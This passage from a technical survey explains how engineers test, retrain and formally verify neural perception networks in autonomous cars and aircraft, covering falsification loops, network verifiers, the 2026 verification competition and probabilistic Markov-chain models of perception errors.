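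To cover the region completely, an engineer could divide it into small cells. For each cell, they would have to prove either that the network classifies every image in it correctly or that the car stays safe whatever the network reports. The first proof (see "Proving properties of the network alone") would have to include the renderer as well as the network, because the cells are defined by positions and brightness, not pixels. The second requires a vehicle model simple enough to analyse.

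### Injecting errors into driving software

In several closed-loop experiments from 2025 and 2026, researchers chose a perception failure and measured what the rest of the car did, rather than searching for scenes in which perception fails. These experiments show how a perception error affects newer driving software, but not how often the error would occur on its own.

*Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) changes the perception results as they are passed to the controller. It can produce six types of false output and measures their effect on collisions and on the smallest distance to another vehicle. The method doesn't require a particular network or realistic images, so it avoids errors caused by the renderer. It could also supplement the always-wrong classifier with more varied failures.

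In other experiments, attacks cause the errors. *Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2025) delayed the laser data that Autoware received in a simulated city, so the data were genuine but out of date. In one scenario the car failed to perceive an obstacle, and in another it made an emergency stop for a vehicle that had already passed. A test that checks each laser scan separately would miss this fault, because only the timing of the data is wrong.

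*From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026) tested cars that share their sensor data, using a set of research components in the CARLA simulator. An attacker falsified its reported position by at most half a metre, which was enough to make a vehicle in the next lane appear to be in the victim's lane. The victim braked for that vehicle on 9 of 12 roads that it had previously driven without trouble.

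## Retraining the detector on its failures

A failed scene from a falsification tool comes with its correct boxes, so engineers can add it to the detector's training set without paying anyone to label it. Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues (2018), in *Counterexample-Guided Data Augmentation*, organise this as a loop:

1. Pick a scene from the semantic feature space and render it.
2. Run the detector on the image and compare its boxes with the true ones.
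3. If the detector is wrong, keep the image and record the scene's features in an error table.
4. Once there are enough failures, add them to the training set and retrain.
5. Start again with the retrained detector.

The loop is modelled on counterexample-guided inductive synthesis, a method of writing programs automatically. For example, a tool might have to write a program that returns the larger of two numbers. Given only the example that (3, 1) should return 3, it might produce "return the first number". A checker finds that this fails on (1, 3), so the tool's next program has to fit both examples. Eventually the tool produces "return the first number if it is greater, otherwise the second", and the checker proves that this is correct for every input.

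Retraining a detector on images it got wrong does not guarantee that it will be correct on every image. Training lowers the average error over the whole training set, so the network may still get some of the added images wrong. Searching for failures by sampling also cannot prove that none are left.

### Retraining SqueezeDet

Dreossi and colleagues tested the loop on SqueezeDet with an image generator that pastes pictures of cars onto pictures of roads. The generator's feature space has 14 dimensions: the background, the models and positions of up to three cars, and the picture's brightness, sharpness, contrast and colour. They trained SqueezeDet on 1,500 random images and tested it on 750 others. Its precision on the test images averaged 0.985 per image, and its recall averaged 0.984.

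Next, the researchers collected 1,500 failures with each of four sampling methods. They added half of each set to the training images and kept the other half for testing. An image counted as a failure if the detector's precision or recall on it was below 0.75. No image has more than three cars, so missing one car is enough to count as a failure. One false detection is also enough, unless the detector correctly found three cars.

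The table gives precision and then recall, averaged over five repetitions. The gains are in percentage points, averaged over five test sets of failures.

| Images added to the training set | Random failures | Cross-entropy failures | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.617, 0.743 | 0.372, 0.487 | – |
| Cropped, flipped and blurred copies | 0.691, 0.808 | 0.392, 0.512 | 4.9, 4.5 |
| Random failures | 0.763, 0.867 | 0.589, 0.724 | 14.4, 14.6 |
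| Halton failures | 0.792, 0.867 | 0.564, 0.669 | 16.0, 14.6 |
| Cross-entropy failures | 0.778, 0.780 | 0.614, 0.701 | 16.1, 6.2 |
| Random failures, kept diverse | 0.752, 0.864 | 0.606, 0.720 | 14.9, 14.3 |

The low scores in the first row are expected, since the researchers chose only images on which the network had failed. They are also compatible with the 0.985, because failures are rare in ordinary test sets. In a separate count, SqueezeDet failed on 103 of 10,000 randomly sampled scenes, or about 1%, so an ordinary test set of 750 images would contain about eight failures.

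Adding failures to the training set improved the detector about three times as much as standard augmentation, which adds altered copies of existing images. The exception was recall after training on failures found by the cross-entropy sampler. That sampler tends to find similar failures, so the network probably learns less from them. For the last row, the researchers required any two scenes to differ in background or car model, or to be at least 0.5 apart in the other ten dimensions.

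The comparison with ordinary augmentation isn't quite fair, though, because altered copies contain no new scenes. Part of the gain may come from adding 750 new scenes, whether or not the detector had failed on them. A test with 750 random new scenes would have separated the two effects, but Dreossi and colleagues don't report one.

### Later rounds

All of these test sets contain failures of the original network. In a second experiment, Dreossi and colleagues repeated the loop with random sampling and looked for each new network's own failures.

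| Network | On the original 750 test images | On its own failures |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.985, 0.984 | 0.696, 0.798 |
| Best after one round | 0.988, 0.991 | 0.592, 0.841 |
| Best after two rounds | 0.990, 0.994 | 0.531, 0.702 |

The networks improved on ordinary images, but each still had failures. Training on the newest failures also partly undid an earlier repair. The best network after two rounds had a precision of 0.865 on the failures from the first round. Four third-round networks, trained with different numbers of added failures, had a precision of only 0.711 to 0.838 on those same images.

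Finding enough failures took about 6 hours in the first round, 14 in the second and 26 in the third. The researchers stopped the fourth round after more than 50 hours. They describe this growing difficulty as "an informal, empirical measure of increasing assurance", which seems about right. If each round collected the same number of failures and each try took the same amount of time, the failure rate in the third round was roughly a quarter of the rate in the first.

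Search time does not give an upper bound on the errors that remain. It depends on the sampler and the computer, and it would hardly change if the detector still failed on a small cluster of scenes that random sampling rarely hits. A car could drive into such a scene and stay in it for several seconds. The experiment also used only synthetic images. Dreossi and colleagues chose this so that the training images, test images and failures would come from one source, and they leave photographs to future work.

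### Error tables

An error table can speed up the search for failures. Dreossi and colleagues analyse its columns in two ways, depending on whether a column's values have an order.

For ordered features such as brightness or position, Dreossi and colleagues use principal component analysis to find the direction in which the failures are most spread out. In one experiment, the weights in this direction were 0.77 for the first car's sideways position, 0.44 for brightness, 0.33 for contrast and 0.28 for sharpness. A large weight means that failures occur over a wide range of that feature, which suggests that the feature matters little. Dreossi and colleagues define large weights this way, but elsewhere in the paper they conclude from them that the network is sensitive to those features.

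For unordered features, the researchers count which values occur together most often. The most common car models were a white Porsche, a yellow Corvette and a light green Fiat, and the most common backgrounds included a narrow forest bridge and an indoor car park. In a set of 500 failures, 13 showed a forest road with a white car seen from behind and the other cars facing the camera. The researchers summarise this as "The model does not detect white cars driving away from us in forest roads". Thirteen cases out of 500 are weak evidence for such a general statement, particularly because an error table contains only failures. Without knowing how often the detector handled the same combination correctly, we cannot tell whether the combination is difficult or just common.

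A better way to test such patterns is to use them to find more failures. When Dreossi and colleagues searched only the parts of the feature space that the error table pointed to, they found 329 failures in 10,000 tries, compared with 103 for random sampling. This suggests that the patterns were real. However, a Halton sequence, which spreads points evenly, found 287 without any table. That is odd, because evenly spread and random points should both hit failures in proportion to the space the failures occupy, and the researchers don't explain the difference. The stronger evidence for error tables is that they reduced the number of images needed for retraining. Retraining on 250 images chosen with the table gave a precision of 0.766 and a recall of 0.881 on a mixed set of failures, almost the same as retraining on 750 random failures (0.770 and 0.882).

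### Choosing hard scenes in advance

An engineer who already knows which scenes are difficult can generate them instead of searching for them. Fremont and colleagues ran SqueezeDet on scenes from Grand Theft Auto V and used Scenic programs to create extra training images of hard cases, such as a car that partly hides another. Ordinary data contain few of these. If they make up 1% of a 1,500-image training set, there are only 15 examples, and a short program can produce hundreds more.

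Adding hard scenes to the training set makes it less like ordinary driving, which can do harm. *Analyzing and Improving Neural Networks by Generating Semantic Counterexamples through Differentiable Rendering* (Jain, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) gives an example with SqueezeDet. Its renderer calculates how each scene feature affects the detector's error, so the search can move directly towards failure instead of sampling. Changing one feature at a time had almost no effect, but changing the cars' positions, headings and shapes together reduced mean average precision from 99.4% to 65.9%.

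They then replaced a quarter of the training images with such counterexamples and retrained.

| Mean average precision | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| On counterexamples | 65.9% | 72.8% |
| On ordinary images | 99.4% | 84.7% |

The detector gained 7 points on hard images and lost 15 on ordinary ones. By a rough calculation, retraining would improve overall performance only if more than two thirds of the scenes on the road were as hard as the counterexamples. Poor image quality may partly explain the loss, because people rated the realism of these images at only 4.7 out of 10. Replacing training images instead of adding to them may also have contributed. Dreossi and colleagues saw no such drop, and an image classifier that Jain and colleagues retrained in a similar way lost less than one point on ordinary images, so the loss isn't inevitable. But anyone who retrains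 a detector on its failures has to test it again on other kinds of images.

### The car still hits the cow

None of these experiments included a moving car. In *Semantic Adversarial Deep Learning*, Dreossi and colleagues returned to the simulated car that brakes when a small network recognises a cow. They added misclassified images to the network's training set and trained two new versions with different measures of error. Both reached about 92% accuracy on the validation images, but in the simulator both still let the car hit a cow in one of the positions the search had found.

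The collisions did happen at a lower speed, because the retrained networks recognised the cow earlier. The researchers do not report the speeds, but the car from the earlier examples, travelling at 20 metres a second, illustrates the possible effect. If its network first recognises an obstacle at 15 metres, the car brakes over the last 11 metres and hits the obstacle at about 15 metres a second. If retraining moves the first detection to 22 metres, the car hits it at 10.6 metres a second, with half the energy. The slower collision would do less harm, but the car still violates the requirement because it needs 29 metres to stop.

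The same paper has a warning about judging a network by its score on past failures. One of the error measures was a form of hinge loss,

loss = max(0, k + highest confidence in a wrong class − confidence in the right class).

With a negative k, a wrong answer adds nothing to the loss as long as the network isn't too confident in it. At k = −0.1, the cow network classified 89% of the earlier failures correctly, but its accuracy on the original test set was 50%, no better than chance. The formula may explain this, because a network that gives "cow" and "not cow" equal confidence has a loss of zero on every image, so training doesn't push it to choose between them. If most of the earlier failures were missed cows, a network that very slightly favours "cow" on every image would do well on them. Dreossi and colleagues call the result very preliminary.

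There are several reasons why correcting the errors a search has found may not correct the car:

- The requirement depends on when the detector first reports the obstacle. A network can get many more images right without reporting it early enough.
- Retraining changes the whole network, so scenes that it used to handle correctly can become failures.
- A retrained detector makes the car brake at different moments. The car then sees the obstacle from distances and speeds that the old failures didn't include.
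- The fault may lie in the controller or the brakes, and then no amount of retraining will help.

Engineers can check the last of these by running the failed scenes again with perfect perception.

### TaxiNet

Researchers at Boeing and two Californian universities made this check in a fuller study of an aircraft. TaxiNet is an experimental Boeing system that steers a plane along a runway. A neural network takes each image from a forward-facing camera on the right wing and estimates the plane's distance from the centreline and the angle between its heading and the centreline. A handwritten controller turns these estimates into a steering command. The network doesn't output bounding boxes, but it is part of the same kind of closed loop as the braking system's detector. According to *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023), the network has 24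 layers, five of them convolutional.

Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, used VerifAI and the flight simulator X-Plane to find TaxiNet's failures and retrain it. Boeing requires the plane to stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline. As many test runs began up to 8 metres away from it, the researchers weakened this to

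◇_[0,10] □(distance from the centreline ≤ 1.5),

which means that within 10 seconds the plane must come within 1.5 metres and then stay there. Each run lasted 30 seconds. The feature space had six dimensions, covering the plane's starting position and heading, the clouds, the rain and the time of day. Boeing didn't tell the university team which images it had used for training, so the team couldn't guess the gaps in advance.

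In more than 4,000 random runs, TaxiNet met the requirement only 55.2% of the time, and the plane left the runway in 9.1% of runs. The researchers then plotted the robustness value against each feature. TaxiNet did badly in the early morning, when the light was dim. The plane also veered off the runway when it started about 1,350 to 1,500 metres along it, where another runway crosses and hides the markings.

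A third pattern, irregular performance on cloudless afternoons, was harder to explain because the images were bright and clear. The researchers noticed that the plane's shadow moved across the picture during those hours. When they simulated the same times of day again without shadows, the irregular failures disappeared. Because only the shadows changed, this test is much better evidence of a cause than counting which features recur in an error table.

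They also replaced the network's estimates with the true values and repeated the failed runs. Every run then met the requirement, so the network's errors had caused all of these failures.

For the redesign, the researchers generated a new training set of the same size as Boeing's.

| Version of TaxiNet | Runs that met the requirement | Runs that left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 55.2% | 9.1% |
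| Retrained on random scenes | 82% | 3.9% |
| Retrained on Halton scenes | 83% | 0.6% |

Unlike the cow experiment, this study shows that retraining can make a complete system much safer, at least in simulation. The team generated the new images from the same general Scenic program it had used for testing, with its full range of weather and times of day, rather than selecting scenes where the network had failed. This may have been enough because nearly half of all runs with the original network went wrong, so random new scenes would include many it could not handle. Selecting failures matters more for SqueezeDet, which failed on only about 1% of scenes.

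The new versions no longer had trouble with particular times of day or types of cloud, but about one run in six still violated the requirement. The version trained on Halton scenes also still failed at the crossing runway. To address this, Fremont and colleagues changed the Scenic program to produce more training images from planes starting between 1,200 and 1,600 metres along the runway. They also extended Scenic so that VerifAI's cross-entropy sampler can find such a range by itself, so an engineer doesn't have to write a new program for every kind of failure. TaxiNet has since become a standard test case, and "Modelling perception errors as probabilities" covers a different analysis of it.

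### Training on the requirement itself

Adding failures to the training set still treats every wrong box as equally bad. The alternative is to reward the detector for what the car does. This is difficult because normal training requires calculating how a small change in the network's weights would change that reward, and nobody can do that through a driving simulator and an ordinary control program.

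Fan and colleagues, whose two detectors appeared earlier, get round this with reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for its actions. They treat the camera image as the situation s and the detector's boxes as the action a. The detector chooses its boxes at random according to its own probabilities π, the car drives, and the rules produce a score R for the run. The weights θ then move in the direction

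E[ Σ ∇ log π_θ(a | s) · R ],

where the sum covers all frames of a run and E is the average over runs. This makes boxes that led to high rewards more likely. The simulator affects only R, which is just a number, so it can be a black box.

In practice the method resembles ordinary training. When a wrong box leads to a rule violation, Fan and colleagues replace it with the correct box and use the violation score as the reward. The network always learns the correct box, but it learns most from errors followed by the worst driving. The score counts violations from the frame with the error to the end of the run, so a violation caused by one error can also count toward another error's score.

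The complete reward is β·r_pc + (1 − β)·r_rb, where r_pc rewards accurate boxes, r_rb comes from the driving rules and β sets the balance. The two versions compared earlier each used only one of these rewards. The version that mixed them was not the best. In clear weather, its collision score was 46, slightly worse than the 43 for accuracy alone and much worse than the 25 for the rules alone. In medium fog, it identified more of the relevant objects than the rules-only version (69% against 63%) but had a higher collision score (86 against 47).

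These differences may be partly due to chance. Fan and colleagues trained on 100 runs of 10 seconds each, about 17 minutes of simulated driving, and give a single score for each version without repeating the training. The approach also ties the detector to one controller and one set of rules. If engineers later let the car change lanes, they would have to retrain the detector, because objects outside the car's lane, which the current rules ignore, would start to matter.

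Liao and colleagues used a simpler form of the same idea when they gave extra weight to near-side errors in training SparseDrive. Their method requires no simulator during training and doesn't depend on a particular controller. But the weights reflect a general judgement about which errors are dangerous, so an error not covered by that judgement gets no extra weight even if it makes the car crash.

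## Proving properties of the network alone

However long engineers search and retrain, sampling cannot show that a detector has no failures left. A network verifier can show this for a limited set of inputs. It takes a trained network f, a set X of inputs and a set Y of acceptable outputs, and tries to prove that

f(x) ∈ Y for every x in X.

The set X usually contains too many inputs to try one by one, so the verifier has to reason about the network's formulas. The proof does not involve the vehicle, the road or the brakes.

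Most proofs about image networks concern local robustness. X then consists of an image x₀ and every image whose pixels each differ from those of x₀ by at most a small amount ε. For a classifier that labels x₀ as a pedestrian, Y consists of all outputs in which "pedestrian" has the highest score. Verifiers usually search for a counterexample, which is an image in X whose output lies outside Y. If they prove that none exists, the network is robust around x₀.

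### Bounding a network with two neurons

Most verifiers are designed mainly for networks whose neurons apply the function ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. A network with one input and two such neurons is enough to show the main methods:

y = ReLU(x − 0.5) + ReLU(0.5 − x).

Suppose x can lie anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6 and the requirement is y ≤ 0.15. Because y is the distance between x and 0.5, it ranges from 0 to 0.1, so the requirement holds. Nobody can check a real network by inspection like this.

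One method translates the network exactly into constraints for a logical or integer solver. Suppose a neuron's input z lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive. The neuron gets an extra variable s, which must be 0 or 1, and its output a must satisfy

a ≥ 0,  a ≥ z,  a ≤ u·s,  a ≤ z − l·(1 − s).

With s = 1 these constraints force a = z, and with s = 0 they force a = 0, so they describe ReLU exactly. In the example, l is −0.1 and u is 0.1 for both neurons. The solver searches for an x that gives y > 0.15. If both neurons have s = 1, or both have s = 0, x must be 0.5 and y is 0. If only one has s = 1, y is at most 0.1. No x gives y > 0.15, so the requirement is proved.

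Interval propagation is much faster. It carries a lowest and a highest possible value through the network, layer by layer. Both x − 0.5 and 0.5 − x lie between −0.1 and 0.1, so each ReLU outputs a value between 0 and 0.1, and the sum lies between 0 and 0.2. That range is twice as wide as the true one, because the method treats the two neurons independently, although they can't both be positive for the same x. It therefore can't prove y ≤ 0.15. The method is still sound, since the true range always lies inside the computed one, but it can raise false alarms about correct systems, as Urban and Miné explain for this kind of analysis in general.

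Splitting the input at 0.5 recovers the true range:

| Range of x | ReLU(x − 0.5) | ReLU(0.5 − x) | Bounds on y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 0 to 0.1 | 0 to 0.1 | 0 to 0.2 |
| 0.4 to 0.5 | 0 | 0 to 0.1 | 0 to 0.1 |
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 0 to 0.1 | 0 | 0 to 0.1 |

Verifiers can also tighten the bounds without splitting, by keeping track of how each neuron depends on the input. For z between −0.1 and 0.1, ReLU(z) never rises above the straight line 0.5z + 0.05. Adding the lines for the two neurons gives

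y ≤ 0.5(x − 0.5) + 0.05 + 0.5(0.5 − x) + 0.05 = 0.1.

The terms in x cancel and the bound is exact. In larger networks, every line leaves a gap above the true function, and the gaps add up from layer to layer. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) ranks the common methods by speed and tightness. Interval propagation is the fastest and loosest. DeepPoly uses straight lines in a single pass. α-CROWN also adjusts the slopes of the lines, which takes longer but gives the tightest bounds of the three.

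### Why the cases multiply

The leading tools combine these ideas in a method called branch and bound. They compute bounds, stop if the bounds prove the requirement, and otherwise split the problem into two cases and repeat. If the network has only a few inputs, they can split the input ranges, as in the example. An image has thousands of pixels, so they split on neurons instead. One case covers positive inputs to the neuron and the other covers negative inputs.

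The tool needs to split a neuron only if its input can be either positive or negative. With 50 such neurons there are 2⁵⁰ combinations of signs, about 10¹⁵, and a computer that checked a million a second would need almost 36 years. Good bounds let the tool discard whole groups of combinations at once, but nobody knows a method that avoids exponential growth for every network.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) describes a benchmark that shows why verifying a network can be hard. It starts from 3-SAT problems, which ask whether any assignment of yes-or-no variables meets a set of conditions, each involving three variables. The benchmark turns each problem into a ReLU network that has a counterexample exactly when such an assignment exists. A verifier that was fast on all networks would therefore be fast on all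 3-SAT problems, which most computer scientists believe is impossible. But this argument only concerns the worst case. Four tools solved all 100 networks in the benchmark, which had up to 100 variables each.

### Boxes, duplicates and ratios

Detectors are harder to verify than classifiers, partly because it is less obvious what to prove. If the picture gets slightly darker, the second-best box around a car may come to rank above the best one. The detector still finds the car, but a requirement about one particular box would fail. A usable requirement has to accept any good box, so verifying SqueezeDet means considering thousands of alternatives.

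The duplicate filter makes this worse, because the boxes it keeps depend on the order of the scores and on how much each pair of boxes overlaps. The competition's YOLO benchmark leaves the filter out and requires only that at least one raw box still predicts the same object with enough confidence. This doesn't guarantee that the filter would keep that box, since it could delete the box if a badly placed one with a higher score overlapped it enough.

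The third difficulty is intersection over union, a ratio whose numerator and denominator both depend on the position of the predicted box. In *Verification for Object Detection*, Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2024) first use an existing verifier to compute how far each edge of the predicted box can move, then compute the worst possible overlap with the true box.

Suppose the true box is 100 pixels wide and 50 high, and the verifier shows that each predicted edge is within 5 pixels of the true one. Ordinary interval arithmetic combines the smallest shared area, 90 × 40 = 3,600, with the largest predicted box, 110 × 60 = 6,600, and gets

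3,600 / (5,000 + 6,600 − 3,600) = 0.45.

But no single box has both of these areas. The overlap score never falls when one edge moves towards its true position, so the worst case has every edge at one end of its range. Cohen and colleagues therefore check only 16 boxes. The lowest score here is 3,600 / 5,000 = 0.72, for the 90 by 40 box inside the true one. KITTI's threshold for a car is 0.7, so the exact calculation proves that the box is acceptable, but the simple calculation doesn't.

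They applied this to detecting runways for landing aircraft and finding handwritten digits, using 40 images for each, and report that the exact bounds did better than the simple ones. The runway network had three convolutional layers, took 256-by-256-pixel images and output a single box, so there were no duplicates to filter. The random pixel changes were at most 0.002. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is about half a brightness level in an ordinary image file, which has 256 levels. The limit for changes in overall brightness was ten times larger, or about five levels.

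Proofs for full-size detectors were still impractical at that time. *ROSAR* (2024), a study of object detection in sonar images, considered them infeasible in most cases for a detector like YOLOX and used attacks to look for failures instead.

### Landmarks on a parked aircraft

*From Decoupled to Coupled* (Luo and Liu, 2026) verifies a network that finds 23 fixed points, called keypoints, on a parked aeroplane. A second program uses them to calculate the plane's position and orientation relative to the camera. Errors in different keypoints can partly cancel, so the limit that matters applies to the errors jointly. Suppose the result depends on the sum of two errors, and that sum must stay between −2 and 2. A tool that checks the keypoints separately has to keep each error between −1 and 1. It would reject errors of 1.5 and −0.5, although their sum is only 1.

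Luo and Liu derive joint limits on the keypoints from the permitted error in position and orientation. The network outputs one map per keypoint, and the highest value in each map marks the predicted location. Bound propagation gives a set that contains every map the network could produce. An integer solver then searches this set for maps whose highest values lie outside the joint limits. If it finds none, the network is robust. Otherwise, the result is "unknown", because the set also contains maps that the network never produces.

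The network has about 657,000 parameters and takes images of 64 by 64 pixels, which have less than 1% as many input values as SqueezeDet's images. Luo and Liu pasted people and vehicles into the images and tried to prove robustness for all blends of the original image with one to four altered ones.

| Permitted error | Proved, one altered image, objects beside the plane | Proved, four altered images, objects overlapping the plane |
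|---|---|---|
| 10° and 4 to 20 m | 99.5% | 51.6% |
| 5° and 2 to 10 m | 99.0% | 46.8% |
| 2° and 0.8 to 4 m | 71.6% | 20.9% |
| 1° and 0.4 to 2 m | 10.3% | 1.9% |

An earlier method that checks each point separately proved 47.5% in the easiest case and none when the researchers halved the permitted error. On a server with eight graphics cards, the average running time at the loosest limit rose from 12 seconds for one altered image with objects beside the plane to 231 seconds for four altered images with overlapping objects. Luo and Liu report similar success rates for changes of one or two brightness levels and for contrast changes of up to 1%.

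The percentages count only images on which the unaltered network was accurate enough. At the strictest limit, 97 of the 200 images qualified, so the 10.3% amounts to ten proofs, or 5% of all the images. Random testing found no failure in 88.7% of the same 97 cases. Luo and Liu attribute the gap between 10.3% and 88.7% to loose bounds, which seems likely, although the 100 random samples could have missed failures in some cases.

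The blends are also less realistic than they sound. Mixing the original picture with one that contains a person only makes the person fade in from transparent to solid, so the proof doesn't cover a scene where the person stands one step further to the left.

### The 2026 competition

Every year the competition runs the main verification tools on the same problems and on hardware of equal cost. The 2026 edition had 13 tools and 3,373 problems in its main track. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 problems, 1,982 by proof and 1,182 by counterexample. It computes linear bounds on a graphics card and splits a problem into smaller cases when the bounds are too loose. Vibecheck, which two researchers at Stony Brook University built in two months with an AI coding assistant, came a close second.

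These are α,β-CROWN's results on some of the benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Proofs | Counterexamples | Unsolved or wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu), five inputs | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| VGGNet16, a photograph classifier | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Simplified YOLO detector | 66 | 0 | 6 |
| Traffic sign classifiers | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Classifiers trained for robustness | 27 | 11 | 22 |

The collision-avoidance problems are a good measure of progress. When researchers first tackled them, some took days and others never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186, with a limit of about two minutes per problem.

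The largest network, VGGNet16, had 138 million parameters, far more than SqueezeDet, but a network's size is a poor guide to how hard the proof is. For example, some of the 18 problems let only a single pixel change. The YOLO detector was a much reduced version that took 52-by-52-pixel images. The time limit averaged five minutes per problem.

The traffic sign results suggest that high accuracy doesn't guarantee robustness. Two of the three classifiers were more than 95% accurate on German road signs. No tool proved any of the 45 robustness properties, and for 36 of them α,β-CROWN found a small pixel change that altered the classifier's answer. This failure rate may not carry over to other classifiers, because the benchmark used only nine images and unusual networks in which most weights could take only two values.

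Engineers can train a network to be easier to verify, but this makes it less accurate. Ladner and colleagues report results for classifiers that sort small photographs into ten classes. One network, trained to tolerate changes of two brightness levels, classified 83.5% of test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove that its answers were both correct and robust for 66.0%. With training for eight levels, these figures fell to 57.2% and 35.5%, and a braking system could not use a classifier that inaccurate.

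Verifiers can be wrong. The competition deducts 150 points for an incorrect result and gives 10 for a correct one. Agate had the most incorrect results, 955, which its developer blames on a bug in how the tool wrote out counterexamples. NeuralSAT had 94, nnenum had 58, α,β-CROWN had one and Vibecheck had none. These counts include missing or invalid counterexamples, so they don't measure how many proofs were false.

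A tool loses points for a false proof only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. On a benchmark of vision transformers, a newer type of image network, a tool called ACT claimed proofs for all 200 problems, while α,β-CROWN claimed 123. ACT's result could be a real advance or a bug. The benchmark's creators had removed most problems with known counterexamples, and they warn that it may not expose unsound tools. The organisers eventually want every tool to output its proof in a form that a separate program can check.

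Many verifiers also assume exact arithmetic, but the computer in a car rounds its results. A proof with a very small margin may therefore not hold for the network as it runs in the car.

### From a stable output to a safe stop

Local robustness compares the network's output on an image x₀ with its outputs on similar images. If a detector misses a pedestrian in x₀, a verifier could therefore correctly prove that it also misses the pedestrian in every similar image. Cohen and colleagues avoid this by comparing the predicted box with the true one, which works only for labelled images. None of these proofs covers scenes missing from the image collection.

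The proofs cover very little of even a single approach to an obstacle. At 20 metres a second, a car whose camera takes ten frames a second moves 2 metres between frames. An obstacle 50 metres away then looks about 4% larger in the next frame. Pixels along its edge change from road to vehicle, usually by far more than a few brightness levels, so a proof for one frame doesn't normally extend to the next. One competition benchmark, MetaRoom, covers camera movement, but over distances such as a hundredth of a millimetre, which the car travels in half a microsecond.

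A detector could be provably robust around every image in a test set and still detect an obstacle too late, when the car is already closer than the 34 metres at which it must start to react.

Defenders of these proofs can reply that the proofs are meant as one part of a larger argument. Aircraft software is already verified this way. Urban and Miné describe how engineers use Frama-C to prove individual functions correct, assuming that the program contains no invalid memory accesses, and use Astrée to prove that assumption. Similarly, a proof about braking could assume a bound on the detector's output, and a separate proof about the network could establish that bound.

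Suppose the car estimates distance from the width of the box, and a vehicle 1.8 metres wide appears 38.1 pixels wide at 34 metres. If the detected box is never more than 2 pixels too narrow, the estimate at that point is at most 34 × 38.1 / 36.1, or 35.9 metres. A controller that brakes whenever the estimate is 36 metres or less will therefore react in time. Luo and Liu work in the other direction, starting with the position error that the task permits and deriving the keypoint errors that the network may make.

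The defenders are also right that a sound proof rules out every failure within the set of inputs it covers. For example, it could show that slight sensor noise will not make detections flicker while the car waits behind another vehicle.

For the braking argument, though, the bound of 2 pixels has to hold for every image that the camera could take at 34 metres, and a local-robustness proof covers only small changes to one image. A competition benchmark called cGAN partly closes this gap. In it, one network generates pictures of a vehicle ahead, and a second network estimates the distance from each picture. The inputs are the true distance and four numbers that control the surroundings, so each proof covers a small range of scenes instead of a small range of pixel values. Of 21 problems, α,β-CROWN proved 8 and found counterexamples for 12. The proofs hold only for pictures that the generator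 can produce, and a real camera will also record others.

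## Modelling perception errors as probabilities

A proof about a network covers small changes to chosen images, but a car's camera records many other images. Engineers can instead accept that the network will sometimes be wrong, measure how often, and calculate how the errors affect the car. This gives the probability that the car will violate the requirement, but doesn't rule out a violation.

### Counting the errors

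One traffic situation can produce many different images, depending on the light, the weather and the camera. A camera and a network together therefore turn each true situation into one of several outputs, each with some probability. To estimate these probabilities, engineers collect labelled images of each situation, run the network on them and count the outputs. The table of counts is called a confusion matrix. If C(s, y) is the number of images of situation s for which the network reports y, the estimated probability of that report is

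α(s, y) = C(s, y) / (total number of images of s).

The table then replaces both the camera and the network in the analysis. Its size depends only on the number of situations and outputs, so a network with a billion parameters is no harder to analyse than a small one.

The rest of the system becomes a discrete-time Markov chain, which consists of a set of states, a probability of starting in each state, and a probability P(s, s′) of moving from state s to state s′ in one step. For each s, the values of P(s, s′) add up to 1. They depend only on the current state, not on how the system got there. To build the chain for a vehicle, an engineer works out, for each state s and possible output y, how the controller responds to y and which state s′ the vehicle moves to next, then adds α(s, y) to P(s, s′).

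A probabilistic model checker, such as PRISM or Storm, computes the probability that a run of the chain satisfies a temporal-logic formula. If the formula says that the system reaches a failure state within n steps, the tool can work backwards. The probability p is always 1 in a failure state. In any other state it is 0 with no steps left, and with n steps left it is

pₙ(s) = Σ P(s, s′) · pₙ₋₁(s′),

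where the sum covers all next states s′. This takes every run of the chain into account, so the result has no sampling error of its own. The numbers in the table do.

### Two chances to see an obstacle

Suppose a car has two chances to detect an obstacle, with a recall of 0.6 far away and 0.8 nearer, and crashes if it misses both. The corresponding Markov chain has four states: far, near, braking and crash. From "near" the car crashes with probability 0.2. From "far" it reaches "near" with probability 0.4, so the crash probability is 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08.

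Now suppose the test data show only that the first recall, p, is between 0.5 and 0.7 and the second, q, is between 0.7 and 0.9. The crash probability is (1 − p)(1 − q), which falls when either recall rises. It is therefore between 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03 and 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15, so an uncertainty of ±0.1 in each recall produces a fivefold range in the crash probability.

If each range has a 95% chance of containing the true recall, the chance that both do may be as low as 90%. For 95% confidence overall, each range needs a confidence level of 97.5%, which takes about 120 images of the far obstacle and 80 of the near one. The images have to be independent, because eighty consecutive frames of one parked van provide little more information than a single frame.

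For larger chains, the tool FACT automates this calculation. It treats every uncertain table entry as an unknown and derives a formula for the failure probability, like (1 − p)(1 − q) but much longer. It then computes a confidence interval for each unknown from the image counts and searches for the lowest and highest values the formula can take within these intervals.

### Stopping for a pedestrian

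Badithela and colleagues showed how to use a confusion matrix to calculate the probability of meeting a temporal-logic requirement. Their car drives along a road divided into 65 cells and must stop in cell 56 only if there is a pedestrian on the pavement next to cell 57. The car can change its speed by one cell per step, and its perception component relabels the pavement at every step. The researchers chose the error rates for illustration. A pedestrian gets the correct label with probability 10/15, "other object" with probability 2/15 and "empty" with probability 3/15.

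A car that starts at 10 cells per step has to slow down at each of the next ten steps to stop in the right place. For the first nine steps, the label can be either "pedestrian" or "other object", because the controller slows down for both. At the last step, it has to be "pedestrian". The probability of stopping correctly is therefore (12/15)⁹ × 10/15, or about 0.09. The paper prints 0.895 for this product, which is ten times too high.

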